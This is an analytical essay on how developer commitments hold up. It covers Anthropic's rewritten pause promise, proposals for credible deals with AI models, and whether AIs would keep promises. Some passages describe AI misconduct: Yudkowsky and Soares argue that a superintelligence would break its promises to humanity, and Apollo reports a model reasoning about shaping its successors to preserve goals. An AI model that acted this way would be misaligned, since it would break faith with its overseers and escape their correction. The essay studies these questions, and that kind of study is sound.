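Anthropic's best-known promise to the public has already changed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI safety levels, which are numbered sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more capable of causing a catastrophe. The company committed to pause developing more capable models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the precautions for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a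 pause.

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the original with version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

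| | 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its models outgrow its safeguards | When it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and its safety case is too weak, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| What happens if rivals are reckless | Their models don't lower the standard for Anthropic's | Anthropic does not commit to meeting its recommendations for the industry alone |
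| Pausing in other cases | Not needed, since the duty was general | Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company | The board, in consultation with the same trust |

"Highly capable" here refers roughly to models that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

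Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that it often can't tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

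Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI developers as worthless. The research organisation GovAI was milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain a commitment it won't follow, but worried that other developers would weaken their own policies in response.

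Whether Anthropic broke its 2023 promise depends on whether it was ever required to pause. The promise was conditional, so Anthropic would have broken it by continuing to train or release models that its safeguards could not match. The company says it put the third level's safeguards in place in May 2025, applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, and rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. If this is accurate, Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause.

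It had done something similar on a smaller scale. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for the fourth level before training a model that needed the third. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated the third level's safeguards.

The rewrite also did not release Anthropic from its promise. The board and the trust both belong to the side that made the promise, and nobody asked the public, which has no procedure for agreeing anyway.

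Anthropic's best defence is that the 2023 policy allowed amendments. The policy said the text would change and required board approval, consultation with the trust and publication before any change took effect. But Anthropic also said in it that it expected most updates to be incremental. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments. Ordinary competition is a much weaker reason, and it was foreseeable, since a footnote in the same document warned against a "race to the bottom" and ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state that had foreseen a change of circumstances so clearly could not use it to escape a treaty.

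"Permitted amendment" is still the most accurate of the three descriptions, provided the board followed its procedure. But if a company can rewrite its promise to pause, it has promised only to pause or to announce a change of policy first. Anthropic kept that weaker promise after encouraging people to rely on the stronger one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew had orders not to untie him even if he begged, whereas Anthropic could amend its 2023 policy itself.

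Some people probably relied on the pause commitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Anyone who turned down another job because of the pause commitment has a complaint like the fishing village's, even though the amendment left the company's record consistent. Turnover can't explain the amendment, because Dario Amodei was chief executive in both 2023 and 2026.

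On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). Mowshowitz reported that many critics expected Anthropic to do nothing that would much interfere with its business. These decisions suggest they were too pessimistic.

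Anthropic is therefore doing part of what it stopped promising to do. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He describes the new steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. Unless one of that policy's conditions applies, the company could end the pause early without breaking a promise.

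### Making promises to models believable

A model has more trouble than the public judging a developer's promise, because developers test models in invented situations and control almost everything the models see. Suppose Larch offers Larch-2 a payment for admitting that its goals differ from the company's. Larch-2 could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test and that it will never receive the money.

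Lukas Finnveden proposes three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*:

- *No deception about deals*: the developer lists the situations in which it may want to bargain honestly with a model, and never fakes them in experiments.
- *An honesty string*: the developer chooses a particular piece of text, always tells the truth where that text appears, and stops outside users from entering it.
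- *Compensation*: if a model helps people at a cost to its own interests, especially because someone deceived it, the developer tries to make up the loss later.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. A few administrators could place statements between special tags, and the company would promise not to lie within those tags, with narrow exceptions for early training data and some safety tests. A compliance officer would review the logged uses and publish a report every quarter. The company would keep the weights of every model it deploys, unless a model asked otherwise, so that it could compensate the model later. The draft states only a broad intention to compensate models, because Forethought has not worked out the details.

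These plans work differently for copies of one model and for its successors. Finnveden suggests telling a model that the company has made a deal with a copy of it, and that it should carry out the copy's side because it shares the copy's goals. Larch-2 could reject this reasoning if the deal was with Larch-1, because its own training may have given it different goals. Forethought also doesn't know whether to compensate the weights, a single running copy or a larger system containing many copies. Paying Larch-2 for a sacrifice that Larch-1 made might compensate the wrong individual.

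A developer's reputation could pass from one model to the next more easily. Forethought wants training data to include internal records of how the company followed its honesty policy, including any violations. Larch-2 could then learn whether Larch had kept its word to Larch-1. The record would help only an honest company, and it would work best if the company could not easily change the rules. Forethought does not say how such a policy should be amended but urges any company that adopts one to spell out the procedure, which seems like good advice given the history of the pause commitment.

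Another approach gives the claim to people who can enforce it. A court won't hear a model's complaint, so Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that the developer sign a contract with trusted people, who can sue if the developer doesn't pay. The model might promise to be safe and useful from 2026 to 2028, and these people would use the payment as the model wished. In a related plan, a foundation with a board of trustees would represent the models' interests. The models would then have an institution as durable as the developer on their side, which could still press the claim after the model had retired and the staff who made the deal had left.

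One objection to Nardo's proposal was that the trusted people might keep the money, though an independent agent could hold it until payment was due. Even then, the model would have to believe that the contract existed. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from the law. One commenter feared that a manipulative AI could exploit people who felt they owed it something. That danger would be greatest if the model were paid while it could still do serious harm, so another commenter wanted to delay payment until society could reliably detect and stop dangerous AIs.

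### Whether an AI would keep its side

Even with honest developers, a bargain would fail if the models broke their promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a bargain with a young AI that people can still switch off. The people let the AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to use a good share of the universe's resources for humanity's benefit.

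Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the promise. People often keep their word even when they would gain by cheating, because they evolved a general dislike of cheating instead of the ability to calculate when a reputation matters. Training an AI is a different process that would probably not produce the same instinct. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, since nobody could punish it. They point out that European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once those peoples could no longer resist.

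Even if an AI could bind itself, people would need to know that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these people to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, the car is worth buying only if it has a more than 80 per cent chance of working. A salesman who knows that the buyer can't tell good cars from bad ones will offer the bad ones.

The problem is easier for programs that can read each other's code. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different. But people can't yet read an AI well enough to predict what it would do as a superintelligence.

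Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI that made the promise would still exist to keep it. They allow that a weaker AI might promise sincerely, but they would treat the smarter version as "a different person", much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four.

This last argument is weaker than the others, because institutions regularly keep promises that none of their present members made. They do so partly because courts, lenders and colleagues press them to. A superintelligence beyond anyone's control would not face that pressure, even if it were clearly the same agent that had made the promise.

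The case is less persuasive for models that a developer can still monitor and replace. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, and Nardo limits the proposal to AIs that could not overpower humanity. A credible payment makes cooperation more attractive to such a model. But the shorter a model's time in service, the less its promise is worth. One commenter objected that a promise covering several years requires an agent that lasts that long, and Nardo agreed that the models of 2025 were nothing like such an agent. If Larch-1 promises not to sabotage the company's research until 2028 and Larch-2 takes over in 2027, the company gets one year less of good conduct than it paid for. It must then make a new deal with Larch-2 or rely on training.

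### Evidence from current models

A developer could try to pass on a commitment by writing it down for the next model. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested how well AI agents use an identity written for them. They created sixteen fictional profiles, each with a name, an earlier "parent" identity, a mission with lasting commitments, a ranking of values, and rules about who could change the profile. The agent loaded its profile from a private file at the start of each conversation. They gave three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, 32 tests on each profile, for a total of 1,536 responses.

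When Zhao and Zhao asked directly for the parent's name, the agents gave it in all 48 combinations of profile and model. When they asked for a short self-description that included where the agent came from, only one of the 48 answers contained the name. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, parent and collaborator rose from none to seven when the prompt asked for each item explicitly. An agent can therefore fail to use a stored fact without the right cue. Similarly, Larch-2 might recite the promise about alerts perfectly when asked, yet overlook it while handling a prescription.

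The same written profile also led to different conduct in different models. On one set of eight profiles, Luna and Terra scored about 56 per cent and Sol about 80 per cent in tests of whether agents acted on their stated values and habits. Scores for accepting authorised changes and rejecting unauthorised ones ranged from 52 to 89 per cent across both sets. These figures are rough because Zhao and Zhao took only one response per test and the grades depended on the grader. Claude Opus 5 marked the same answers 12.5 points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra. Each of the three models also started afresh, and Zhao and Zhao point out that they never moved a working agent from one model to another.

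Training might pass on values more reliably than a file does. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct then fell to almost nothing on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from advising someone else. Training also helped when it used stories about AIs that behaved well or documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants its models to behave and why. Training on examples close to the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. For Larch, this suggests teaching each new model why pharmacists need the alerts, as well as training it on sample prescriptions.

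Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. But a developer can't assume that a value it successfully taught in one setting will guide the model in another.

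A model might also try to influence what its successors value. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. It could also preserve a promise the developer had since given up, or one the model had misunderstood.

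None of these studies tests whether a commitment that a model made or worked under survives the model's replacement. Kutasov and colleagues and Lindsey looked at whether training carries over to new situations, and Apollo observed a model's reasoning but did not show that a successor inherited its goals. A direct test would have Larch-1 work under a promise for a while, then compare copies of Larch-2 that had received the promise through training, through a written record, through both or not at all. The researchers would need cases where keeping the promise had drawbacks and nobody mentioned the promise, and cases where someone falsely claimed that Larch-1 had promised something else. A developer that keeps its old weights could also run Larch-1 on the same cases, to see whether Larch-2 had lost a habit or Larch-1 had never had it.
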